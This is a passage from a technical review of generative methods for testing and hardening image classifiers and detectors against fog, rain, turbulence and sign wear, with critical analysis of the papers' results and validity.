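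In the heaviest snow, MDA, MRT and MAT scored 76.1%, 76.2% and 75.8%, while standard training and l∞ adversarial training scored below 70% and AugMix scored about 55%. There was little room for improvement in mild snow. At severity 2, l∞ training already scored 96.6%, and the best model in a comparison of methods trained at severity 5 scored 97.2%.

Rain was harder, and the severity of the distortions used in training mattered more. The table shows accuracy in the heaviest rain.

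| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AugMix | 29.7 |
| l∞ adversarial | 54.0 |
| Standard | 57.9 |
| MDA, severity 5 | 59.2 |
| MRT, severity 5 | 59.5 |
| MAT, severity 5 | 62.8 |
| MDA, severity 2 | 66.1 |
| MAT, severity 2 | 70.2 |

MDA and MRT were barely better than standard training when they trained on rain at severity 5. Training on milder rain helped much more, even though the test used the heaviest rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the distortion, but they do not establish why. Perhaps the generator imitates heavy rain badly, or hides so much of the sign that the classifier has little to learn from.

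The generated images also made the classifiers less overconfident, which makes their errors in bad weather easier to manage. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the heaviest rain, it was over 30% for standard and l∞ training and 54.6% for AugMix, but 20% to 22% for the three model-based methods trained at severity 5.

Searching for harmful codes was not always worth the extra training time. MAT with ten gradient steps takes much longer to train than MDA, and in snow the two were statistically indistinguishable. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend MDA as an efficient compromise that causes no statistically significant loss at severity 5. This is not true of accuracy in rain, where MAT's 4.1-point lead was significant in their own test (p = 0.016). The near-tie between MDA and MRT is less surprising if this study also chose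 MRT's codes for a whole batch at a time.

The study does not compare the generator with a classifier trained directly on snowy or rainy images. The generator presumably learned from some of these images, while the other methods had none, so the results show that such images help, but not that a generator makes better use of them than direct training. In the lighting experiment, direct training on photographs gave the higher average accuracy. The advantage of an unpaired generator is that it can learn from unlabeled snowy images, whereas direct training needs a label for each one. The study also used a very small classifier and 32 × 32 pixel images, so the size of the gains may not carry over to a modern detector.

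### Proofs over a learned set

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, try to prove that a classifier gives the right answer on every image in a learned set. They join the generator and the classifier f into one network,

Q(z) = f(g(z, x)),

and ask whether any code z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ changes the answer. The image x is fixed, so each proof concerns one photograph.

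Generators typically end in sigmoid functions, smooth S-shaped curves that keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Most tools for proving facts about networks handle only straight-line pieces. The method gets around this as follows:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between straight lines, which allows some outputs that the real network can't produce.
2. Ask the tool whether any allowed output changes the answer. If none does, the proof is complete, because the real network's outputs are among those checked.
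3. If the tool finds a counterexample, run it through the real network. If the answer really changes, the classifier has failed.
4. If not, the loose lines caused the problem. Tighten them near that point with two joined line segments and return to step 2.

Refining the lines only where needed keeps the calculation manageable, although a proof can still run out of time.

Wu and colleagues tested a classifier with standard training on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly. For fog, they obtained proofs for 84 images at δ = 0.1, 64 at δ = 0.2 and 11 at δ = 0.5. For Gaussian blur, they still obtained 94 proofs at the largest radius. For rotated MNIST digits, the count fell from 51 to 1. On MNIST at δ = 0.1, training with MDA raised the proportion of images with a proof from 62.4% to 86.6%, compared with 73.8% for l∞ adversarial training.

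These radii are small. Even with a latent code of only two numbers, fewer than 15% of random draws from a standard normal distribution fall within 0.5 of the centre, and the share shrinks as the code gets longer. The proofs therefore cover distortions near the centre of the learned set and leave out most of what the generator can produce. The fog and blur also come from programs adapted from the common-corruptions benchmark, so these experiments don't cover distortions that exist only as recordings.

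When the method finds a real counterexample, someone has to look at the image to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. The classifier is at fault if the image shows a recognisable car in believable fog. If the car has turned into a grey smear that no fog would produce, the problem is in the generator, and more training images of that kind may repair it. Wu and colleagues regard both outcomes as useful, which seems fair, but only the first is evidence about the classifier's reliability.

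A proof of robustness is useful only if the set of images the generator can produce includes the real distortions. If the generator can't make heavy fog, robustness to fog is easy to prove, but the proof doesn't cover heavy fog. Counterexamples are less useful when the set also includes unrealistic images, because those aren't a fair test of the vision system. The CVAE theorems, which Wu and colleagues describe as guaranteeing realistic images, support the proofs more than the counterexamples because they concern whether the set and its random samples come close to recorded distortions.

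### Generators for turbulence

For the car on the hot road, a learned generator would have to compete with simulators that already work fairly well. In an early attempt, *Learning To Generate Atmospheric Turbulent Images* (2019), Rai and Jawahar trained a GAN on 100,000 pairs of clean and distorted ImageNet photographs. But a physics-based simulator had produced every distorted image, so the GAN learned from simulated turbulence rather than real turbulence.

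The GAN was meant to be faster than the simulator. For one image, the GAN took 0.018 seconds and the simulator took 184, about 10,000 times as long. Most of that time was preparation, however, so the gap was smaller for larger batches. For a thousand images, the GAN took 10.6 seconds and the simulator took 390, about 37 times as long. The phase-to-space transform has since made physical simulation much faster, so there is less reason to replace it with a GAN.

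All the training pairs used one setting: a 300 mm lens with an aperture (D) of 5.57 cm, a distance of 3 km and a Cn² of 3 × 10⁻¹³. For green light, the Fried parameter r0 works out to about 2.4 mm and D/r0 to about 23, far above the 3.75 at which Hu and colleagues call turbulence strong. To test weaker turbulence, such as that of a cooler morning, a tester would have to rerun the simulator and retrain the network.

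The generator also has no latent code. It turns each photograph into one distorted version, with nothing to adjust, so it can't be used for the kind of search described in this section or to give a detector images of the same car through many different states of the air.

Training such a network on pairs is awkward in any case, because turbulence is random. The air may shift an edge to the left or to the right, and the clean image doesn't show which. When training compares the output with the target pixel by pixel, a blurred edge in the middle can score better than a sharp edge on the wrong side. Rai and Jawahar added a discriminator to encourage sharper results, but they also judged the finished images by closeness to the simulated target. Their network reached a PSNR of 18.2 dB, against 17.8 for Pix2Pix (an earlier GAN trained on pairs) and 14.0 for CycleGAN. Closeness to the target is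 a poor measure of realism, since a different random draw of the same turbulence would also differ from the target.

Rai and Jawahar state that their images improve the accuracy of classifiers and segmentation networks in turbulence, but they report no experiment with either. Their comparison with simulated images can't establish that the generated images resemble real turbulence. A generator trained on simulated images is at best as accurate as the simulator.

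Training on real air could capture effects that simulators leave out, but it needs suitable images. If a tester paired a recording of a parked car at dawn with one from the afternoon heat, the generator would learn the changes in light and shadow along with the turbulence. Liu and colleagues paired real clips with the output of an older restoration method, so a generator trained on those pairs would learn to reproduce that method's mistakes in reverse. Unpaired training doesn't need matching scenes, but it gives a weaker guarantee that the generator will keep the car in the picture. A heat chamber would give the cleanest pairs, but only for a short path through hot air.

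## Generators trained or steered to make a vision system fail

The generators described so far learn only to imitate distortions, so a tester who wants fog that makes a vision system fail has to search for it after training. Training can instead reward a generator both for making convincing fog and for causing errors. The trained generator then turns any photograph into a harmful version in a single pass, with no search. Alternatively, a program can steer a finished generator towards errors while it is producing an image.

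The aims of causing errors and producing realistic fog conflict, because the image that causes the largest error may not be a convincing picture of fog. The error reward also changes how often each kind of fog appears, so the failure rate on these images doesn't estimate the failure rate in real fog. To measure the reward's effect, a tester needs to compare this failure rate with the rate on images that the same generator makes without the reward.

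### Fog that turns the steering wheel

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, generated fog to mislead networks that predict a car's steering angle from a view of the road. Such a network N outputs an angle, so it has no class to get wrong. They count an error whenever fog changes the predicted angle by at least θ:

|N(φ(x)) − N(x)| ≥ θ,

where φ is the generator and x the clear image. They reason that a human driver would steer the same way in both images.

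The generator is a CycleGAN trained on about 3,700 clear road images and 3,700 photographs taken in fog in and around Zurich. Only the foggy photographs showed a windscreen wiper and a dashboard. Machiraju and Balasubramanian cropped out both objects, which kept the generator from learning to add a dashboard.

The total loss combines the usual CycleGAN loss with an error term:

L_total = (1 − α) · L_CycleGAN + α · L_regress,

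L_regress = θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The main experiments used α = 0.2 and θ = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

In the loss as printed, θ has no effect on what the generator learns, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient. The loss keeps falling as the deviation grows beyond θ. Yet Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that image quality deteriorated at θ = 0 and that training took much longer at θ = 1. Perhaps θ determined when they stopped training, or perhaps the runs differed by chance. Replacing the error term with max(0, L_regress) would make θ a target, since increasing the deviation beyond θ would no longer reduce that term.

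Two steering networks, AutoPilot and Comma AI, processed two foggy versions of each photograph, one from the plain CycleGAN and one from the CycleGAN trained with the error term. The outputs for the two versions differed by 1.09 ± 0.9 radians (about 62 degrees) for AutoPilot and by 0.76 ± 0.7 radians for Comma AI. With DistanceGAN, another image-translation network, the differences were 1.31 radians for AutoPilot and 0.58 radians for Comma AI.

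These figures compare two foggy images, so they don't show how much plain fog changes the steering. A later experiment allows a rough estimate. In that experiment, the error-seeking fog moved AutoPilot's output by an average of 1.81 radians, apparently measured from its output on the clear image. If both averages cover the same images, plain fog moved the output by an average of at least 1.81 − 1.09 = 0.72 radians, or about 41 degrees. The same calculation gives at least 1.12 radians for Comma AI. Plain fog was therefore already very disruptive, and the error term added at most 1.09 radians to AutoPilot's average change.

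### What the errors cost in realism

Ten people judged the realism of the fog without having seen the clear originals. They accepted the CycleGAN fog made with the error term as real in about 48% of their judgements, and the DistanceGAN version in 44%. Machiraju and Balasubramanian conclude that the quality is comparable to that of real foggy photographs, but they don't report how often the participants accepted the real photographs used as a control. If that figure was 95%, 48% is a poor result. In a direct comparison, 43% preferred the CycleGAN images made with the error term to those made without it.

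The error term changed the fog visibly. On a scale of 0 to 255, the mean squared difference between the two foggy versions was 803, or a typical change of 28 levels per pixel value. Adding plain fog to the clear image changed a typical pixel value by 56 levels. The error-seeking generator therefore had far more freedom than FogFool, whose search could change each pixel by at most about 9.6 levels.

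The weight α sets the trade-off between realism and error. One more radian of deviation lowers the total loss only if the CycleGAN loss rises by less than α/(1 − α). That limit is 0.25 at α = 0.2, 1 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 0.8. At α = 0.2, training took 150 epochs (passes through the training images) and gave fairly clear images. At α = 0.5, image quality collapsed and training took nearly 200 epochs more. At α = 0.8, the images were also worse than at 0.2, and the losses kept oscillating.

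A weighted sum of this kind puts no firm limit on how unrealistic an image may become. In Wong and Kolter's method, the tester fixes the allowed region of latent codes before the search, which must stay inside that region even if larger errors lie outside it. Machiraju and Balasubramanian warn that a blank image could cause the desired deviation. Their main protection is CycleGAN's requirement that a second generator be able to recover the clear image from the foggy one. When they added an error reward to the second generator as well, the images became distorted.

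### Retraining on the harmful fog

Machiraju and Balasubramanian retrained both steering networks on generated fog. The average deviation fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 for Comma AI. The test fog came from the same method as the training fog, and they never tested the networks on real fog, so the improvement may not carry over to it.

Deviation also measures how consistently a network steers rather than how correctly, so a network that always steered straight ahead would have a deviation of zero. Machiraju and Balasubramanian don't report how accurately the retrained networks steered, in fog or in clear weather. A new generator trained against the retrained networks might have found new weaknesses, but they don't report training one.

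*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* compares learned noise with ordinary Gaussian noise. Its noise generator is a small network that learns only from the classifier's errors, not from example photographs. It treats each pixel separately, so it can't draw patterns, and a final step scales the noise to a fixed l2 size. These restrictions take the place of a realism term. A ResNet-50 classifier made its first mistake at a median noise size of 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 16.2 with learned noise.

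The classifier and the noise generator were then trained together, and the classifier was also trained on noise from earlier versions of the generator to keep it robust to them. New generators were then trained from scratch against the finished classifier. They needed a median noise size of 95.4 to mislead it, compared with 15.7 for the original classifier and 31.8 for one trained on Gaussian noise. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than the steering result, because the new generators could adapt to the classifier.

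On the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, training with learned noise gave only slightly higher accuracy (47.7%) than training with Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength (47.1%). Standard training gave 42.3%. A version of the generator that could produce patterns three pixels wide did better on snow, which its noise resembled.

### Damaging images by altering a network

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, also do without photographs of bad weather. They start with networks built for other jobs, such as enlarging or compressing images. Their method, AdversarialAugment, slightly changes such a network's weights so that its output misleads a classifier. If φᵢ are the weights of layer i and δᵢ the changes to them, the limit is

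‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ν · ‖φᵢ‖₂ for every layer.

For CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues found ν = 0.015 suitable, which limits the change in each layer's weights to 1.5% of their size. A further check compares the image with the original using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, and pulls the weights back if the two differ too much.

Calian and colleagues searched for weight changes that would make an enlarging network and a compression network turn clean CIFAR-10 images into their corrupted versions. The enlarging network came close on most corruptions, with an average SSIM of 0.91, while the compression network was better at fog, frost and snow. Neither reproduced snow or brightening well. The search penalised large changes but didn't enforce the 1.5% limit, so the results don't show what the classifiers were trained on.

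Calian and colleagues added their method, AdversarialAugment, to AugMix and DeepAugment, an earlier technique that distorts networks with hand-written random operations. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, this lowered the error on digital corruptions, such as JPEG compression, from 59.13% to 44.34%. The error on weather corruptions barely changed, going from 44.67% to 44.88%. Used alone, AdversarialAugment reduced the weather error from 53.05% to 47.08%, so it seems to cover some of the same weaknesses as the simpler techniques, which need less computation.

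### Steering a diffusion model

The fog, noise and network methods change the air, the sensor or the processing between the scene and the final picture. Three methods from 2025 change the scene itself. Of these, *VENOM* can change the most, because it can generate the whole picture.

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, use Stable Diffusion, a publicly available diffusion model that generates images from text. During the later denoising steps, *VENOM* decodes the unfinished image, runs the classifier on it and computes the gradient g that makes a chosen wrong answer more likely. It then changes the model's compressed image z:

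z′ = z + s · v, with v = β · v_previous + (1 − β) · g.

Here s sets the strength of the push. The average v, known as momentum, smooths out sudden changes of direction between steps.

*VENOM* also has a switch that stops the push as soon as the classifier gives the wrong answer, and restarts it if later denoising restores the right one. The table shows the effect of each part. FID compares two collections of images using features from a neural network, and a lower value means the steered images are closer to unsteered ones. The DiffPure defence tries to clean an image with a diffusion model before classification.

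| Steering | FID | Success (%) | Success against DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 36.11 | 98.80 | 50.74 |
| With momentum | 32.50 | 99.83 | 49.28 |
| With switch | 15.09 | 98.89 | 43.70 |
| With both | 14.49 | 99.18 | 45.63 |

The switch more than halved FID without lowering success on the attacked classifier, so much of the loss of realism came from continuing the attack after the classifier had failed. The steering experiment might have benefited from the same idea, since its loss function rewarded deviations far beyond the target of 0.5 radians.

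An image that only just misleads one classifier may not mislead another. With both parts in use, success rates on three other classifiers were between 35% and 51%. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that some competing methods scored higher on other classifiers, but attribute this to badly corrupted images. They report that two of these methods produced invalid images in nearly half of cases.

Even *VENOM*'s transfer results are hard to interpret, because many of its generated images are misclassified without any attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues dropped 534 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels because the attacked classifier misread images generated from them. With the remaining labels, that classifier still misclassified 28% of unsteered images. The paper gives no such error rate for the other three classifiers, so some of the apparent transfer may come from images that never showed the intended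 object clearly.

*VENOM* doesn't model fog, rain or any other distortion, so its results are useful for deciding how to steer a generator but aren't evidence of how vision systems perform in bad weather.

### Repainting everything except the car

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, use Stable Diffusion to look for rare failures in the object detectors of self-driving cars. One network cuts out the object of interest, such as a white car. The diffusion model then repaints the rest of the picture to match a text prompt, for example an autumn road in fog. At each step, the method adjusts the noise ε in the direction that raises the detector's loss:

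ε′ = ε + η · ∂ℓ/∂ε,

where η is the step size. The car's own pixels stay the same, so a missed car must be due to its new surroundings.

The prompts covered fog, rain, snow, dust storms, glare and night. Only 6.58% of the generated images caused a detection failure. Zarei and colleagues compared 76 generated images with the original car photograph, and 5 out of 76 is 6.58%, so the percentage may represent only five failures. They report no failure rate for unsteered images, so it is unclear whether the steering found failures that ordinary repainting would miss.

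The method represents fog poorly because the road fades while the car keeps all of its contrast, like a cut-out pasted into the fog. A detector that misses the car has failed on an unrealistic scene, and real fog might have made the car harder to see.

Zarei and colleagues found that the detector often missed cars in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain. It sometimes called the car a truck when part of the road was visible behind the car's roof. They also used another diffusion model to turn failure images into short videos, and report that the failures persisted in the generated frames. This suggests that the failures don't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels, but it doesn't show that the original scenes are realistic.

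The language model GPT-4o was given heat maps of the regions that influenced the detector and asked to explain the failures. The detector had misclassified none of the real car photographs, but GPT-4o's explanations suggested that misclassification was likely for all but one of them. A developer would need to test such an explanation before acting on it, for instance by changing only the foliage or the road.

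### Worn traffic signs

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, make a smaller change to the scene by adding rust, cracks, dirt and fading to traffic signs. Their method, AdvWT, first trains a GAN on 2,272 damaged and 2,257 undamaged signs, without matching pairs. This stage only imitates damage. A latent code selects the damage, and a separate search then looks for a code that misleads the classifier:

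1. Draw a random damage code and apply it to a clean sign.
2. Try 30 nearby codes and keep the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence.
3. Widen the search and repeat, for up to 15 rounds, until the answer changes.

The search needs only the classifier's confidence scores, not its gradients. Its average success rate over eight classifiers was 91.4% on a set of 14 sign types and 93.3% on a set of 10. Irshad and colleagues don't report how often random damage codes mislead the same classifiers, so the share of these failures due to the search is unknown.

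Here the balance between realism and error depends on how far the search is allowed to go. By the last round, each number in the code can change by up to 150% of its value, enough to make a positive number negative or a negative one positive. Irshad and colleagues chose this limit because it gave a success rate of about 98%, not because damage stopped looking real beyond it. They tracked realism by measuring SSIM against the clean sign, which is doubtful because a sign covered in real rust also differs greatly from a clean one.

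Their survey, in which 32 people rated images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), is more informative. AdvWT signs looked fairly natural, averaging 3.66 compared with 4.17 for real signs. Attacks that used simulated laser beams and shadows averaged 2.17 and 1.66, respectively. Unlike the fog study, the survey reports a score for real photographs.

Irshad and colleagues describe damage such as rust and fading as developing naturally over time. That is true in general, but natural damage isn't selected for how well it misleads a classifier. They printed an altered 50 km/h sign and photographed it indoors and outdoors, and the classifier misread it. This shows that someone could make a harmful sign on purpose, but not how often weather would produce one.

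Training with AdvWT images also improved classification of real damaged signs. A classifier trained without added damage identified 90.1% of them correctly, compared with 93.4% after training with common corruptions and 95.4% after training with AdvWT images. This is better evidence of practical value than the steering experiment, because the test images were real.

The damage found by the search is unusual. Two classifiers with standard training recognized only 4.6% and 1.3% of AdvWT signs, although such training was enough to recognize about nine in ten real damaged signs. The search may also contribute little to the gain from training. Irshad and colleagues didn't train a classifier on random damage from the same GAN for comparison, and random generated images gave most of the benefit in Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 experiment.

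## Are generated distortions physically correct, and is the label still right?

When a detector misses the car in a generated picture of a hot road, either the detector or the picture may be at fault. Researchers often call such a picture realistic without saying which of three properties they mean:

1. The image looks real to a person.
2. The distortions have the statistics that the physics predicts.
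3. The original answer is still correct, and a careful observer could work it out from the image.

An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. Chan and Chimitt point out that programs combining random pixel shifts with a Gaussian blur produce images that are wavy and blurred like real turbulence but don't follow Kolmogorov's statistics. The 2024 review by Hill and colleagues describes a method that calculates pixel shifts from Cn², focal length and distance. Its distortions also look realistic, but it leaves out blur.

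The third test depends on the task. For example, a perfect simulation of the 4 cm blur described earlier is a fair test for a car detector but not for a plate reader.

The second test applies more to collections of images than to single images. Turbulence may well shift an edge by five pixels in one frame, but it would not shift every edge by five pixels in each of a thousand frames.

### The objection to GAN turbulence

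Chan and Chimitt reject GANs as turbulence simulators. Their argument has four steps:

1. Turbulence theory gives the statistics of a light wave, in particular its phase at the lens.
2. A GAN produces a finished image, with no phase inside it to compare with the theory.
3. Apart from a few quantities that come from averaging over time, the theory gives no statistics for images.
4. So nobody can check a GAN's turbulence against the theory.

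They also complain that the GANs published so far are black boxes that perform poorly on turbulence conditions not in their training data.

The first two steps are correct for an ordinary GAN, and a tester can't avoid them by working backwards from the image to the phase pattern. Rotating any phase pattern on a round lens by 180 degrees and reversing its sign leaves the blur kernel exactly the same, so even a perfect picture of a single point of light fits more than one phase pattern.

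The third step is too strong, as Chan and Chimitt's own book shows. It describes simulators that work directly on images. These simulators set the variance of the shifts from Cn², wavelength and distance, correlate neighbouring shifts, and take the average blur from the theory of short exposures. Because the theory predicts these image statistics, a tester can measure them in a GAN's output and check them against the predicted values.

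Turbulence theory doesn't give the full distribution of blur kernels, so neither GANs nor physical simulators can be fully checked against it. *Real-Time Dense Field Phase-to-Space Simulation of Imaging through Atmospheric Turbulence* (2022) compares its phases and shifts with theoretical curves, but states that no direct comparison is possible for how blur varies across the image. Physical simulators are still easier to verify than GANs because their phases can be inspected.

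Chan and Chimitt's complaint about unseen conditions is plausible, although they cite no experiment for it. Rai and Jawahar's GAN, for example, covers only one turbulence setting. A generator trained at many settings might also work at settings between them, but a tester would have no reason to trust it outside its training range without checking.

Chan and Chimitt give a paper by Feng and colleagues as their example of a GAN for turbulence. The paper is probably *TurbuGAN*. If so, the objection doesn't apply to it, because a physical simulator produces all of its turbulence.

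### Measuring turbulence in the images

People who build simulators already have standard checks. *Accelerating Atmospheric Turbulence Simulation via Learned Phase-to-Space Transform* (2021), which introduced the phase-to-space transform, names two groups of them: statistics of the shifts, and statistics of short and long exposures. A tester can apply versions of both to any generator's output without knowing how the generator works.

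Let a and b be the sideways shifts of two points a distance s apart, σ² the variance of each shift and C(s) their covariance. The average squared difference between them is

E[(a − b)²] = 2(σ² − C(s)).

For neighbouring points, C(s) is almost as large as σ², so the difference is close to zero. As the points move apart, their shifts become less related and the difference grows towards 2σ². A program that shifts every pixel independently gives 2σ² even for neighbours, so it fails this check even if its images look real.

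The theory also fixes the size of the shifts. For a lens of diameter D, the standard result for the variance of the viewing angle in one direction is

σ² = 0.182 · (λ/D)² · (D/r0)^(5/3).

For the car on the desert road, r0 is 1.4 cm and the aperture is 7.1 cm, so σ is about 11.5 microradians. With a 400 mm lens, that is a shift of 4.6 µm on the sensor, or roughly one pixel at the typical size of 5 µm. If a generator typically moves the car by ten pixels, its turbulence is wrong for this camera.

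Averaging over time, the exception that Chan and Chimitt allow, provides another target. Suppose the scene includes a board with stripes a distance p apart. In the average of many frames, turbulence multiplies the contrast of the stripes by

exp( −3.44 · (λL / (p·r0))^(5/3) ).

On the desert road, at 500 metres, stripes 5 cm apart should keep about 53% of their contrast and stripes 2 cm apart about 6%, not counting lens blur. A tester can paste a board with these stripes into the clean picture, generate a thousand distorted versions, average them and measure the stripes' contrast. This check isn't enough by itself, because a generator that gave every frame the same average blur would pass it even though no single frame would look like a short exposure through real air.

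Real turbulence also produces an occasional "lucky" frame, in which the air happens to be calm and the view is nearly sharp. For D/r0 of at least 3.5, Chan and Chimitt give Fried's approximate probability of one as

P ≈ 5.6 · exp( −0.1557 · (D/r0)² ).

At the desert road's value of 5, the chance of a lucky frame is about one in nine (11%). At 8.3, the stronger of the two earlier examples with a 20 cm lens, it is about one in 8,000. Fried defined a lucky frame by its phase, so a tester would have to use image sharpness as a stand-in. The check matters because a detector running on video may find the car in one sharp frame after missing it in eight blurred ones. A GAN that had learned only typical turbulence would omit those sharp frames and make the detector look worse than it is.

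These checks need different amounts of data:

| Check | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Does it look real, and can people name the object? | One image |
| Do neighbouring points shift together? | One image and its clean original, for a rough answer |
| Are the shifts the right size? | Many distorted versions of one scene |
| Is the average blur right? | Many distorted versions of one scene |
| Are sharp frames common enough? | Many distorted versions of one scene |
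| Does the pattern drift with the wind? | A video with its frames in order |

A single image gives only a rough estimate of how shifts at different points are correlated, because it records one state of the air. Averaging over many pairs of points helps, but only if the image is much wider than the distance over which shifts are correlated. Half of these checks need many versions of one scene, which Rai and Jawahar's GAN can't produce.

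### Theory or real footage as the reference

*Simulating Anisoplanatic Turbulence by Sampling Inter-modal and Spatially Correlated Zernike Coefficients* (2020), which describes Chan and Chimitt's earlier simulator, treats visual comparison with field footage as only secondary evidence that a simulator is correct. It argues that without ground truth, the only way to verify a simulator is to compare its output with the theory. It also rejects many existing "ground truth" collections because a hot-air burner produced their turbulence, which doesn't follow the statistics of turbulence over long paths. A generator trained on image pairs filmed over a burner might therefore simulate turbulence along a 500-metre road incorrectly.

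However, following the theory doesn't guarantee a match with real footage. Hill and colleagues report that, judged by eye, this simulator's images closely resemble real ones in slight turbulence. In strong turbulence, the simulated images are blurrier than real ones, and their distortions are more strongly correlated across the image. A careful tester would check a simulator against both theory and real footage, because the two checks can reveal different mistakes.

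### Keeping the network inside a physical model

Another reply to Chan and Chimitt is to use the network for only part of the simulation. In the phase-to-space transform, for example, the phase comes from theory, and a tester can check it. The transform's 2021 paper reports that its shifts match the theoretical curves. This match is little evidence of the network's accuracy, because the shifts are computed directly from the Zernike coefficients, without the network. A tester can check the network separately against the exact formula for the blur kernels.

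The same arrangement could work for fog, with a network generating a map of how thick the fog is and the haze formula turning the map and the distances into an image. Contrast would then fall with distance, as it does in real fog, whatever the network had learned.

Nobody has a theory that gives the right statistics for rust on a sign or a lamp moved across a room. The objection about verification is weaker in these cases, because a tester who gave up the learned generator would have no verifiable simulator to use instead. The available check is to compare the generator's output with recordings held out of its training data.

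### Invalid tests and inflated coverage

Most research on whether the label is still right after distortion comes from software testing, and it uses digits and everyday photographs rather than images of bad weather. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) gave an early warning in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They ran three test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, against eight classifiers, four for handwritten digits (MNIST) and four for photographed house numbers (SVHN).

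One study trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the classifier's own training images to decide which generated images were valid. A VAE reconstructs images well only if they resemble its training data. The study chose the cut-off that best separated real digits from unrelated pictures, such as photographs of clothing, and counted any image that scored below it as invalid. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, including every test generated by DeepConcolic.

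Invalid tests also made the testing look more thorough than it was. Testers have used neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates, much as programmers use the share of code that their tests run. In one example, a hundred valid DeepXplore images activated 36 of a network's 52 neurons (69%), and adding a hundred invalid images raised the total to 42 (81%). Across all the classifiers, generators and four coverage measures, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons.

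No person judged these images, and the VAE was probably too strict. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) tested the same validator on new MNIST images from DLFuzz. The validator accepted only 37% of them, but whenever the two human assessors agreed about an image, they accepted it. Many of the rejected images had only faint noise on the background, which is pure black in MNIST. So some of the 42% were probably readable digits. The result on coverage still holds in a weaker form: images unlike the training data can raise coverage, whether or not people can read them.

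### What people see in generated tests

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that a person can confidently give a label from the system's domain. They used five generators to make images that misled a classifier, starting from the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, from a pizza. They then hired 220 people online and showed each image to two of them. The table gives the percentage of images that people judged valid, followed by the percentage of valid images that kept the original label.

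| Generator | What it alters | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Inner layers of a generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Most of Sinvad's house numbers looked valid but no longer matched their label. People accepted 90% of them as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Nearly all the rest had become a different digit, which the classifier may have read correctly.

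The 50% for DLFuzz on the same collection is suspicious because DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly. SVHN images are tiny and often blurred, so people may have misread some of the originals too. The results have no row for unaltered images, which would have shown whether they did.

The automatic validators agreed with people 78% of the time and erred in both directions. They rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, which are plain black and white, although people recognised 61% of them. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including Sinvad images that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. Neither validator checks the label, so both accept a 5 that has turned into a perfect 6.

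*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and Stable Diffusion as generators under the same search, with 364 people judging the results. The search keeps a population of 25 latent codes, combines and randomly alters the most promising ones, and stops when the classifier's prediction changes. It also keeps each code within the range seen during the generator's training.

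The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes. Each entry is the number of images that were both valid and correctly labelled, out of all those that misled the classifier.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
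| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, only 363 of 1,104 reported failures (33%) were confirmed as real classifier errors. With steps one-tenth the size, the share was 38%. Diffusion did best on CIFAR-10 and produced the most confirmed failures on ImageNet, but it did worst on both digit datasets. Maryam and colleagues report that it produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their own counts, 37 for diffusion and 5 for the GAN, give a ratio of about seven.

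The validity rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two assessors disagreed, while Maryam and colleagues kept them in the total. For instance, both assessors accepted 67 of Sinvad's 100 house-number images and both rejected 7, so the validity rate is 90% if the disagreements are left out and 67% if they are kept in.

These figures probably overstate the danger for fog or turbulence. In most of these generators, the latent code controls the object itself, so changing it can turn a 5 into a 6. In a distortion generator g(z, x), the code z is meant to control only the distortion. Fog is more likely to hide a car completely than to turn it into a lorry.

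More recent studies ask people more precise questions. In *XMutant* (2025), an image counted as valid if people reported seeing any digit, and as label-preserving only if they reported the intended one. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also has people rate realism from 0 to 1 and lets them answer "unsure", so it can report ambiguity separately. It considers cartoon-like images arguably invalid even when the object is recognisable. Riccio and Tonella disagree, because a digitally altered dog may look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. For a roadside camera, the stricter view seems better because the scenes it films will not look like cartoons.

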